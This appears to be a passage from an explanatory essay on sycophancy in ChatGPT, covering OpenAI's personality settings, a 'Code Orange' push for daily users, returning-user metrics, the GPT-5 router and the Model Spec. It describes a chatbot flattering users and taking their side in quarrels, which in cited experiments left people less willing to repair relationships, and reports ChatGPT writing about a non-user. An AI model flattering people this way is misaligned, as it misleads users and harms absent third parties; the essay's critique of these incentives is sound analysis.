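By mid-October Sam Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again, writing that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose among personalities that included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", an idea from OpenAI's first post on the rollback. This choice may help somebody who wants blunt criticism. It helps less in a quarrel, because a person who is sure she is right has little reason to pick the candid setting, and the person she is quarrelling with can't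 pick it for her.

*Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that friendliness "drives engagement and revenue", as it does on social media. It adds that companies that can shape a chatbot's voice cannot plausibly claim to be mere conduits for other people's content. The pursuit of revenue could encourage sycophancy even if nobody at OpenAI wants it. If a friendlier model brings people back more often, staff responsible for growth will favour it, and the friendlier versions that do best may also be the ones that agree most with users.

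### Does a returning user show that ChatGPT is useful?

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four of them who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

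Only two months after OpenAI released a less validating model, the head of the product was treating its weaker appeal as an urgent problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the memo asked anyone to make the model more agreeable, and OpenAI could have pursued the goal with faster replies, better search or new features. But employees choosing between two versions of ChatGPT that autumn would have known which result their managers hoped for.

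OpenAI argues that people return because the product helps them. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to returning users because their return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI had made the same argument in August, writing that it cared more about whether users had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It also watched whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. It told users "Our goals are aligned with yours", reasoning that someone who gets real help will keep subscribing.

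This argument has some merit. People do abandon tools that waste their time, and a user who has come back for months has had many chances to notice bad advice. In that respect, daily use is a better measure than a thumbs-up, which a user may give after a single flattering reply.

But people also come back to a chatbot because it takes their side. If usefulness is measured by whether they return, the chatbot that took people's side in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues would have counted as the more useful one, although it made them less willing to repair their relationship with the other person.

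Good advice about a quarrel can reduce use. If the woman calls her sister after one conversation and they make up, she has no more to ask about it, but if she cuts her sister off, she may return every week with another message to interpret or another relative who has sided with her sister. OpenAI recognises in its remark about less time in the product that good help can end a conversation. A target for daily users does not distinguish people who stop because they were helped from people who stop for other reasons, and "aligned with yours" leaves out the sister, who is not using the product.

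OpenAI also continued to use people's preferences to improve ChatGPT, including in choosing which model answered them. GPT-5 included a router, which sends each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model. OpenAI trained it continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a reply, and measured correctness. The router doesn't write advice, and both models scored well below GPT-4o on sycophancy, so any effect on advice about a couple's quarrel was probably small.

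In March 2026 OpenAI drew attention to a commitment in the *Model Spec* to optimise replies for "user benefit" and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a useful public standard because critics can quote it if the company breaks it. However, it only states an intention, and OpenAI decides which time on its site is beneficial. OpenAI deliberately leaves details such as its exact training recipes out of the document, so outsiders cannot use it to check how much weight users' approval now carries. The commitment also does not determine how managers choose between finished models, a decision in which they put usage figures ahead of testers' doubts in April 2025.

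The lawsuits may do more to change OpenAI's incentives. Most of them concern harm to users, but Jane Doe is suing over reports that ChatGPT wrote about her for someone else. If she wins, the company will have a financial reason to consider people who never take part in the conversation.
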